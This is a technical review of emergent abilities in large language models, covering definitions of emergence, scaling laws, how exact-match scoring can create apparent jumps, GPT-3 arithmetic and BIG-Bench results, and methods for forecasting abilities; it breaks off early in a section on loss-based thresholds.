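# Theories of intelligence and the emergence of abilities in large neural networks

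## Emergence, intelligence and what an explanation must do

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more data, and most of the improvement has been gradual. But small models appear to lack some abilities that large models have, and few models fall in between. Since about 2022 researchers have called these emergent abilities, and the standard example is adding three-digit numbers.

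Researchers disagree about what causes such jumps. Some think a new mechanism forms inside the network once it is large enough or has trained for long enough. Others look for the minimum amount of data or computation that a task requires. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested. The answer matters for safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that abrupt changes make it hard to forecast when a model will acquire a dangerous ability.

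Part of the dispute is about the word "emergence". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives described the original claim of emergence as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". But Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had already warned in the paper that made the claim, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, that strict scoring can hide steady progress. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what grows smoothly as a model gets larger.

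### Training, loss and scale

A program first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the function returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training starts from random parameters. At each step, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, calculates how to change each parameter to make that token more probable, and changes them all slightly. As CSET stresses, engineers specify how the network learns from data and leave the rest to training, so nobody enters facts such as "apples grow on trees" by hand.

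The measure of success in this process is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(token *t* | all earlier tokens), summed over the T tokens of a text.

A lower loss means a better prediction. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69, and if the probability is one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6.

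Scale means the size of the training effort, measured in parameters, training tokens, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For a standard transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, a common approximation is six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Parameters and compute usually rise together, but not always, so "larger" is ambiguous unless the measure is specified. For example, Wei and colleagues point out that Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but used similar compute.

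A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, which lets researchers plot an ability against training time as well as model size. A random seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as drawing all the weights again. A plot with only one training run at each model size therefore cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

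When researchers plot loss against scale, they get a regular curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve, typically L = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where L is loss, C is training compute, L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and a and b are constants found by the fit. According to Wei and colleagues, such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude.

We can learn little about a model's ability to add from the smooth curve, first because it shows the average loss over all tokens. Suppose that one token in a million in the training text is the answer to a three-digit sum. If the model's probability for those tokens rises from 1 per cent to 90 per cent, its loss on them falls by 4.5, but the overall average falls by only 0.0000045. That change is too small to see on the curve, whether the improvement took one doubling of scale or ten.

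The other reason is that benchmarks seldom report loss. They apply a metric, which is a rule for turning a model's outputs into a score. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, whereas a continuous metric changes gradually with the model's probabilities. A model can therefore improve steadily for a long time while its exact-match score stays at zero. The point at which a score first rises above chance is called its threshold, and a score can cross its threshold without any sudden change in the network.

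### Definitions of emergence

The term "emergence" came to machine learning from physics. Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972) argued that large collections of simple parts show regularities that are hard to work out from the laws of the parts. Papers on AI usually quote the sentence "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", which Wei and colleagues adapted from Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist inspired by Anderson's essay. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review by a physicist, stays closer to the older usage and defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property that no part has, as a piece of gold is shiny although a gold atom is not. In McKenzie's view, nobody has established that discontinuity or unpredictability is either necessary or sufficient for novelty. This is awkward for the literature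 on language models, which relies on both.

Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence by whether the behaviour of the whole can be derived from its parts. Mark Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules, but can be derived only by running the system step by step. The usual example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours, and there is no short cut for working out the patterns that appear. David Chalmers defines strong emergence as the case where truths about the whole do not follow from truths about the parts even in principle. CSET rightly sets strong emergence aside for deep learning, because anyone with a model's weights and enough time could compute its output by hand.

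Wei and colleagues gave a narrower definition that is easier to check, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In this report, "emergent ability" has that sense unless qualified. Wei and colleagues add that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models, and that performance stays near chance up to a threshold and then rises well above it. CSET points out that the short definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the argument depends on both. Taken literally, the definition would count a professional basketball player's skills as emergent because he lacked them at age five.

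A more demanding definition comes from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. For them, emergence is a reorganisation inside a system that allows a new and shorter description of it, one that still predicts what the system will do while leaving out the microscopic detail. Fluid dynamics is their model case. An engineer can predict the flow of water from a few bulk quantities without following any molecule. Nothing in this has to happen suddenly. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

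- the reorganisation arises as the number of parts grows;
- it arises at a critical value of some control variable;
- the system compresses its information and makes use of the compressed form;
- it finds new basic elements in which to encode regularities;
- what it acquired on one task serves it on others.

Three-digit addition shows how much these definitions differ. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 13 billion parameters got 8 per cent of the sums right and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

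| Definition | What it requires | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson, as adapted by Steinhardt | More of the same produces a qualitative change | Meets it, if mostly wrong to mostly right is a change of quality |
| Weak emergence (Bedau) | Follows from the parts, but only by running the system | Probably meets it |
| Strong emergence (Chalmers) | Does not follow from the parts even in principle | Fails |
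| Wei and colleagues | Absent in smaller models, present in larger ones | Meets it, on exact match |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Internal reorganisation that permits a shorter description | Accuracy alone cannot settle it |

Suppose a large model had memorized the sums of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, while a small model had room for hardly any. The large model's ability to add them would be emergent under the definition of Wei and colleagues but not under that of Krakauer and colleagues, because a list of 810,000 facts compresses nothing. If the large model had instead learned to add digit by digit and carry, its ability could satisfy both definitions, even though its score would be the same. Krakauer and colleagues make a related point about computer programs. A program that lacks its last control loop starts working as soon as somebody adds it, yet nobody would call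 that jump emergence.

They are also cautious because language models are what they call "knowledge-in" systems. A crystal's order arises from many identical atoms following simple rules, whereas a language model takes in a vast amount of structured human text, and training adjusts each parameter individually. If the ability was already in the data, its appearance in the model may be closer to programming than to crystallisation. The control variable also differs, since temperature is a single number while "scale" stands for billions of interacting parameters and tokens.

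Krakauer and colleagues discuss OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello that seems to have formed an internal representation of the board. They consider this the right kind of evidence for emergence, though it falls outside the definition of Wei and colleagues because it doesn't compare models of different sizes. However, one later analysis described the supposed board model as a large bag of heuristics, and Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence that the representation causes the correct moves to be weak.

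Havlík takes nearly the opposite position. He argues that the disputes over metrics and thresholds miss the point, since an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network rather than to any single neuron, and arises from the non-linear cooperation of simple units. This use of "emergence" is coherent and close to McKenzie's. But it makes almost everything a network learns emergent, including what the smallest models can do, so it cannot help explain why one ability appears later than another.

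Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They consider a calculator capable but not intelligent. It outdoes any person at arithmetic, but it cannot see that one of its procedures resembles another and adapt it. They take intelligence to be the use of a few compact ideas across many problems, as when physicists carried the inverse square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. They summarise this as "less is more", in contrast to Anderson's "more is different", and conclude that language models show emergent capability at best. As support they cite work in which monkeys and people came to form the same pattern of activity in the hippocampus, the monkeys through long trial and error and the people within minutes of a spoken instruction. They write that nobody has demonstrated this in a language model. However, a written prompt also changes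 a model's behaviour at once and without retraining, so the comparison depends on what the instruction does inside the network.

### Emergence as a statement about limits

In 2026 several authors tried to replace the verbal definitions with mathematical ones, and nearly all of them write about infinitely large models. The reason comes from physics, where a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's behaviour as one quantity passes a critical value. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that, strictly speaking, such a transition exists only in the limit of a very large system. In any finite system the measured quantities typically change smoothly, even if steeply. Other authors use the term more loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* applies it to any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming that the two kinds of shift happen together.

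Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, begins by insisting that a claim of emergence name its parts. Let M_s be a sequence of models indexed by s, which may be size, training time or something else. Let D_λ be a distribution of questions under a task condition λ, and m a scoring rule. The "ability observable" is then

A_s(λ) = the average of m(M_s, x, y) over question–answer pairs (x, y) drawn from D_λ.

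Changing the models, the questions or the scoring rule gives a different observable. An observable is a candidate for emergence if its curve A_s(λ) is smooth for each finite s, but the limiting curve A_∞(λ) changes sharply near some critical λ_c. A simple example is A_s(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(λ−λ_c))). It rises from 10 to 90 per cent over an interval of about 4.4/s, so the step narrows as s grows and becomes vertical only in the limit as s tends to infinity.

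In this definition, the sharp step occurs as λ varies (say, the variety of tasks in the training data), not as s varies. The familiar plots of emergent abilities vary scale and hold the task fixed, so a result like Zhao's does not directly explain them. Zhao connects the two with a margin condition. If the limiting model clears the pass mark by a margin Δ, a finite model shows the ability once its errors from imperfect optimisation, limited architecture and limited data add up to less than Δ. A prediction of when an ability arrives should take this form, but Zhao calls the accompanying error bound schematic, and it yields no number for any actual model. Zhao reserves the term "mechanistic emergence" for cases where a hidden mechanism converges to something qualitatively different from what small models use, and asks for evidence from interventions such as disabling the mechanism. This is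 close to Krakauer and colleagues' requirement of internal reorganisation.

The part played by scoring has received a formal treatment too. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, prove that a jump in a thresholded score does not imply a jump in the model's underlying confidence. Suppose that confidence in the right answer approaches 1 as 1 − aλ^(−α), where λ now stands for scale. It passes a pass mark τ when aλ^(−α) has shrunk to 1 − τ, which happens at

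λ_τ = (a/(1 − τ))^(1/α).

If the answer has k parts and all must be right, the chance of some error is roughly k times as large, and the crossing point rises by a factor of k^(1/α). With α = 0.5, an answer in four parts needs sixteen times the scale of an answer in one. Alpay and Alakkad tested a panel of existing language models and found that, as predicted, exact match stayed near zero until a single system crossed, while a graded score rose smoothly. This is weak evidence, because only one system crossed and the panel was made up of different products rather than a controlled series in which only scale varies. They do not claim that every jump is an artefact. The theorem shows that a jump in the score alone is compatible with either an artefact of scoring or a sudden change in ability.

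In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) define emergent intelligence by a limit rather than a jump in performance. They write performance as a function E(N, P, K) of data size, model size and training steps, and say that a model displays emergent intelligence if E approaches a limit as all three go to infinity. A scaling law then describes how fast E approaches that limit. They show that the limit exists only if the deeper layers of the network do not amplify differences between inputs and settle towards a common operation quickly enough. They conclude that networks built like GPT-2 meet these conditions and networks built like GPT-1 do not. This may be a useful theory of when it makes sense to keep adding layers, but it is a very permissive definition of emergence, because a family of models whose performance settled at chance level would also meet it.

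*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a formal counterpart to weak emergence, based on how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rule can be simple to state, yet applying it many times can take more computation than such a learner has. The learner then does better to acquire a longer description made of higher-level patterns. The supporting experiment trains a transformer on the output of a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life. No one has proven that the Game of Life itself satisfies the definition.

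### Intelligence and learning are separate questions

The claim that a model can suddenly add and the claim that it has become intelligent are easy to conflate, but they belong to different theories. Theories of intelligence define intelligence and specify how to measure it. One family identifies it with prediction, so the better a system predicts (or, equivalently, compresses) what it observes, the more intelligent it is. Another identifies it with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. A third identifies it with efficient learning, meaning how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The "less is more" idea of Krakauer and colleagues is closest to this third family.

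Theories of how networks learn describe how training changes the parameters, in what order, and how much data and compute the changes require. Such a theory could predict, to the nearest billion parameters, the model size at which addition appears, without settling whether a model that can add is intelligent. Conversely, a perfect measure of intelligence could rank every model without explaining why a particular ability appeared when it did.

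### Four tests

An account of emergent abilities should therefore face the same four questions whichever camp it comes from.

1. Which abilities appear with scale, and which do not?
2. At what point does each appear?
3. Why is the change abrupt?
4. Does the claim survive a change of metric?

Two early suggestions by Wei and colleagues illustrate these questions. The first is that a task needing *l* sequential steps may require a network with a number of layers at least proportional to *l*. This identifies a class of abilities, ties the threshold to a countable quantity, and gives a reason for abruptness, since a network with too few layers cannot finish the computation. It doesn't cover tasks that need few steps, and it applies less well when a model can write down intermediate results and read them back. The second is that larger models have room to store more facts. This may well explain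 why they do better at quizzes, but it gives no reason for a sudden jump, because facts accumulate one by one.

Which abilities appear is the question that theories address least often. Krakauer and colleagues admit that they cannot predict which tasks need only a bigger model and which require a change in the model's internal organisation.

An explanation of when an ability appears is much more useful if it predicts that point in advance. CSET observes that the continuous metrics that smoothed out the known jumps came after researchers had found the jumps. The record of forecasts is mixed. In a competition that Steinhardt ran, forecasters in 2021 badly underestimated what language models would do by 2022, and did much better a year later. Wei and colleagues also warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data can lower it. A threshold stated in parameters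 may therefore hold for one family of models and fail for the next.

Changing the metric is the easiest test to run, and it applies to both explanations. Anyone who attributes a jump to the scoring should be able to produce a continuous metric on which the same models improve smoothly, while anyone who attributes it to a new mechanism should find a sharp bend in some quantity other than exact match or, better, find the mechanism. Zhao would also vary the prompt, because examples in it may supply part of the ability, and split the benchmark by difficulty. Suppose that, as models grow, accuracy on the easy half of a test falls from 80 to 50 per cent while accuracy on the hard half rises from 20 to 50, so that the average stays at 50 throughout. If accuracy on the easy half then stops falling, the average starts to rise, and the models seem to have gained a new ability on the hard questions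 when they had been improving on them all along.

A jump that fails this test can still matter. CSET remarks that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all. Someone who needs the correct sum, for example, cannot use an answer with only two of its three digits right.

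## Arithmetic in GPT-3 and the effect of scoring

Three-digit addition became the standard example because the smaller GPT-3 models could hardly do it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, describe performance on multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters and then rising sharply. For three-digit sums, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give only 1 per cent accuracy at about 6 billion parameters, before the rise from 8 per cent at 13 billion to 80 per cent at 175 billion. GPT-3 has no size between 13 and 175 billion, so the steepest part of the curve is a line joining two models, one about thirteen times larger than the other.

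### The jump in BIG-Bench

BIG-Bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), released in 2022, was a much broader set of tests. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks, and performance on most of them rose smoothly with model size. One exception was an arithmetic task that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. Wei and colleagues plotted scores on this task against training compute, with two worked examples in each prompt. GPT-3 scored near zero until about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA, a family of Google models, did so until about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters).

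LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter model used almost exactly as much training compute as GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter model but could not do the task. It had more than twice as many parameters but was trained on fewer than half as many tokens (132 billion against 300 billion). So neither compute nor parameter count alone determines the threshold. The two families were also trained on different text, so we can't conclude that the number of tokens made the difference.

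Arithmetic is also a poor guide to which abilities improve suddenly. When Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by hand, they put a separate set called "simple arithmetic" among the tasks that improve smoothly. Relatively few of the tasks tagged as arithmetic or mathematics were emergent. The tags with the highest shares of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend in the list.

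In the Word in Context task, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suspected that the problem was its design, since GPT-3 reads text in one direction and learns by predicting the next token. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But PaLM, a later Google model that also reads in one direction, rose above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3. Experts had looked for a structural limit because performance stayed flat as GPT-3 grew, but more scale was enough, perhaps helped by PaLM's better data.

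### How exact match turns a smooth curve into a jump

The BIG-Bench researchers themselves noticed that some of the leaps disappeared when they gave partial credit. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this observation into a quantitative argument. Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

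loss(N) = (c/N)^a, with constants c and a greater than zero.

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so that probability is

p(N) = e^(−loss(N)),

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now let the answer have L tokens, and give credit only if all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

exact match ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss(N)).

For an answer of five tokens the numbers are as follows.

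| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Chance that all five are right (p⁵) | Expected number of right tokens (5p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 4.5 |

Each step of 0.2 in p adds one correct token on average, so the values in the last column rise linearly. The exact-match score rises by 3 percentage points in the first step and by 42 in the last.

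A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. At p = 0.3 the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.00243. On a test with 100 questions, the expected number of correct answers is about 0.24, and the probability of seeing none is 0.99757¹⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. A researcher would most likely record a score of zero and conclude that the model cannot do the task. The researcher would need about 1,230 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a limit of resolution, since a test can't measure differences much smaller than one divided by the number of questions.

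When the curve is plotted against the logarithm of model size, as is usual, a longer answer makes the rise happen at larger model sizes but doesn't make it steeper. L multiplies the loss, so the curve for L tokens is the one-token curve moved to models L^(1/a) times as large, which is the same delay that Alpay and Alakkad derived for answers in several parts. This shift puts the flat beginning of the curve among models that people have built and tested.

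GPT-3's published scores on three-digit sums fit this formula surprisingly well. The negative logarithm of accuracy is 4.6 for the model with 6.7 billion parameters, 2.5 at 13 billion and 0.22 at 175 billion. A power law through the first two points has an exponent of about 0.9 and gives an accuracy of 79 per cent for the largest model, against the reported 80. This fit was made in hindsight, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model's reported accuracy of 1 per cent is rounded. If the true value were 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, the forecast would be 87 or 71 per cent. Still, the two smaller models' scores held a good deal of information about the largest model's score, which extending the accuracy curve by eye would have missed. The formula does not explain the exponent. Average loss on text falls far more slowly with model size, so something made addition improve much faster than prediction in general.

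Multiple-choice questions need a separate argument, because the answer may be a single token. The usual metric gives 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and 0 otherwise. With two options, the score stays at 0 when the probability of the right one rises from 0.30 to 0.45, then jumps to 1 when it reaches 0.55. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls from 0.49 to 0.30 and then to 0.20, where lower is better. The choice of metric therefore explains a jump on one question, but a benchmark score is an average over many questions, and it will rise gradually if they cross the halfway mark at different model sizes. The average jumps only if many questions cross at about the same size, and the choice of metric doesn't explain why they would.

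### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on the GPT-3 family, through OpenAI's public interface. They asked four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. They scored the same outputs by accuracy and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. The models showed the familiar jump in accuracy when the answer had four or five digits, but improved gradually when scored by edit distance.

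They also kept accuracy as the metric and generated more questions. With this finer resolution, every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is the more convincing of the two results because it shows that the small models' accuracy was low but not zero. The evidence that accuracy improves smoothly with model size is weaker, because there are only four sizes. None falls between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues had placed the jump at 13 billion.

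Berti and colleagues object that the edit-distance curves are irregular for some answer lengths and that Schaeffer and colleagues offer no statistical test of how well their formula fits. They also find edit distance a strange measure of arithmetic, since 2724 is only one edit away from 9724, the sum of 4237 and 5487, but is wrong by 7,000. They are right, but even a poor test of arithmetic can show whether the outputs change gradually, which is all the argument requires. Their objection to the graphs is stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues switched to a logarithmic vertical axis to show that jumps "evaporate" with more test data. This made the small models' improvement visible, but on the ordinary scale accuracy still goes from below 10 per cent to nearly 100.

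A deeper problem is the assumption that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. This assumption isn't needed, because the probability of a whole answer is always the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the earlier tokens being right. But the assumption that these probabilities are all equal fails in practice. When two numbers are added, the leading digit of the answer may depend on a carry from every column to its right, while the last digit depends on only one column.

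A gradual metric can hide a jump in accuracy on a single token when some tokens are harder than others. Suppose that two models get four of the five tokens right with probability 0.95 each, and that the probability for the remaining token is 0.1 in the smaller model and 0.9 in the larger. Exact match rises from 8 to 73 per cent, while the expected number of correct tokens rises only from 3.9 to 4.7. The whole gain comes from one token, perhaps because the larger model has learned to carry. A smooth edit-distance curve is therefore compatible with an abrupt change in one part of the computation, and detecting that change would require a separate curve for each token.

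### Which metrics produce jumps

The second test was a survey of published claims. Other model families were private in 2023, so Schaeffer and colleagues worked from the scores in BIG-Bench. They reasoned that jumps caused by the models should appear under every reasonable metric, while jumps caused by the scoring should appear mostly under a few. To find candidates, they used an emergence score from BIG-Bench, roughly the difference between the best and worst performance divided by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities, more than 92 per cent fell under exact match or the multiple-choice metric.

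The figure of 92 per cent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those two metrics may also score most of the tasks in BIG-Bench. Most of the jumps would then fall under them whatever the cause. A better test would compare the rate of jumps under these metrics with the rate under others, ideally on the same tasks. Berti and colleagues also object that the cut-off for the emergence score, which they give as 100, is too strict. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would receive an emergence score of only 8.5.

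Schaeffer and colleagues did compare metrics on the same tasks for LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. On several multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy jumped, the Brier score improved smoothly. But the Brier score can improve without any gain in skill. A model that guesses on two-option questions and assigns a probability of 1 to each guess is wrong half the time, so its average Brier score is 0.5. A model that always assigns 0.5 to both options has no more skill but gets a better score of 0.25.

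There is some evidence that LaMDA improved partly in this way. Wei and colleagues examined three multiple-choice tasks and found that, as the models grew, the average log-probabilities of both the right and wrong options rose, while accuracy at first stayed flat. They attribute this to larger models making fewer extreme predictions. The right and wrong options separated only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose as they did. The smooth improvement before that point may have had little to do with distinguishing right options from wrong ones.

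This analysis comes from the paper that Schaeffer and colleagues were criticising, in which Wei and colleagues had already considered the problem in some depth. They warned about strict scoring and also measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped. Loss fell on all six even while the usual score stayed near chance. They still thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps. Abilities also jump on classification tasks, where partial credit for a long answer is not at issue. On three tasks with written answers, the jump remained under every metric BIG-Bench provides, including some that compare words or phrases rather than whole strings.

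Schaeffer and colleagues have an answer to each. Multiple-choice scoring is a step function, as the example with two options shows. Two of the partial-credit metrics, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, respond sharply to small changes in the error rate in their simulations, so a jump under them is weak evidence of a jump in ability. The remaining evidence is the loss curves. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei points to a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss itself has a large kink at the scale where the score rises sharply. Exact-match scoring can't have caused that kink. Berti and colleagues also cite later experiments in which jumps persist under the Brier score and other continuous metrics.

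### Making jumps on purpose

For their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps in the scores of image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a metric that counts only the pictures whose error is below a fixed cut-off. With a suitable cut-off, the score stayed near zero for the smaller networks and then rose sharply. They got the same effect with transformers that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a sequence correctly. They also got it with an older type of image network on handwritten digits.

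These experiments show that a metric can create a jump where the underlying errors change smoothly, but they cannot show that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they write that readers should not conclude from their paper that large language models cannot have such abilities.

The claim became stronger in public. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes Schaeffer on artificial general intelligence: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." That conclusion does not follow from the experiments. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because the critique does not explain which metrics will improve abruptly, or when.

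### Smoothness and prediction

Wei replies mainly that he had seen no substantial evidence that a gradual metric lets researchers forecast the score they care about, though he grants that such a metric would be very valuable. His own group's loss curves had not yielded such a forecast. He also argues, much as CSET does, that a nearly correct sum is of little use.

I think these two replies differ in strength.

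People care about the jump because a fully correct answer is useful, but that usefulness has nothing to do with what causes the jump. The lack of forecasts matters more, because finding a smooth curve after the jump does not make the jump predictable.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Anyone who knows to measure the height can predict the success. For many reasoning tasks, though, nobody knows in advance which simpler components to measure. A long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every step does, and researchers may be unable to list the steps until a model has solved the task. In that case, they could predict the next model's loss precisely without knowing which new problems it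 would solve.

### Measuring very small success rates

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to forecast the strict score itself. Their method, PassUntil, draws random answers from a model until a fixed number r of them are correct, then estimates the success rate as r/K, where K is the number of answers drawn. They set r to 1 or 2 and allowed up to 100,000 attempts per question, so the method can detect success rates of around one in 100,000, where an ordinary test would record zero. It works only where guessing almost never succeeds, which excludes multiple-choice questions.

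Hu and colleagues derived the earlier formula from the scaling law for loss. The success rate is about e^(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. If the formula holds, plotting log(−log(success rate)) against log N gives a straight line, which researchers can extend to larger models. Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, fitted the curves to the models with up to 1.5 billion, and predicted the success rate of the largest.

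| Task | Predicted | Measured | Error relative to measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (HumanEval), first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing code (HumanEval), second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The error of 0.05 per cent that Hu and colleagues report in their abstract is the smallest of the four. The largest is for Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task with a reputation for emergence. The target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model in the fit, and it still failed on at least 94 per cent of attempts in every task. The experiment therefore shows that progress below the visible threshold is real and fairly regular, but not that the regularity continues through the jump in performance.

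Some tasks did not follow the formula even at this resolution. Hu and colleagues examined eight "unnatural in-context learning" tasks from BIG-Bench, in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples in the prompt. On five, the success rate rose faster than the formula allows, and the growth sped up as the models got larger, which they call accelerated emergence. The other three had incomplete data because the smallest models produced no correct answer in 100,000 attempts. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact shapes of the curves are uncertain.

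Wei and colleagues had classified these same in-context tasks as smoothly improving, and Emoji Movie as emergent. But Hu and colleagues found that Emoji Movie roughly follows the formula, while most of the in-context tasks depart from it. A task can evidently show a visible jump on an ordinary graph without departing from the expected growth, or depart from that growth without a visible jump.

The acceleration is also evidence against a popular explanation, that abilities jump because they require several steps. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step follows the formula, the success rate of the whole task grows no faster than the formula predicts. Easy steps improve quickly at first, and after that the hardest step limits progress on the task. The proof does not cover steps that themselves accelerate, but it rules out the simple version of the explanation, in which the whole task accelerates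 even though its steps do not.

Hu and colleagues propose instead that a network contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can each solve the task. A circuit that improves slowly may account for the few successes of small models, until one that improves faster overtakes it. If the network's success rate is that of its best circuit, it starts to rise faster at that point. A version with two circuits fits the data better than the original formula, but it also has more adjustable constants. Hu and colleagues did not look for the circuits inside their models, and they describe their validation of the idea as superficial. If they are right, forecasts based on small models could be badly wrong, because larger models would rely on a different circuit.

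Later work has extended the range of such forecasts. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They found that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power law in training compute, after a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests. When they extrapolated to runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, their predictions of accuracy were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on a benchmark of school mathematics problems. But they fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore forecast how an ability grows once it is visible, but not when it will first appear.

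## Exam questions and thresholds in loss, data and format

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects, ranging from high-school to professional level. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25 per cent. Small language models score no better than this, while larger ones score higher. All-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't explain the difference, because each answer is a single letter. The test is also large enough to detect slight progress. A guessing model will usually score within 0.7 points of 25 per cent, so a model that knew the answers to 2 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest would score detectably higher. Researchers have looked to the loss, the training data and the format of the questions to explain why models improve on many questions at about the same time.

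### Loss as the measure of progress

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, questioned whether model size is the right quantity to plot. Models trained with the same compute can reach different losses, depending on how developers divide that compute between parameters and data. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, outscores the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, although it was trained with less compute.

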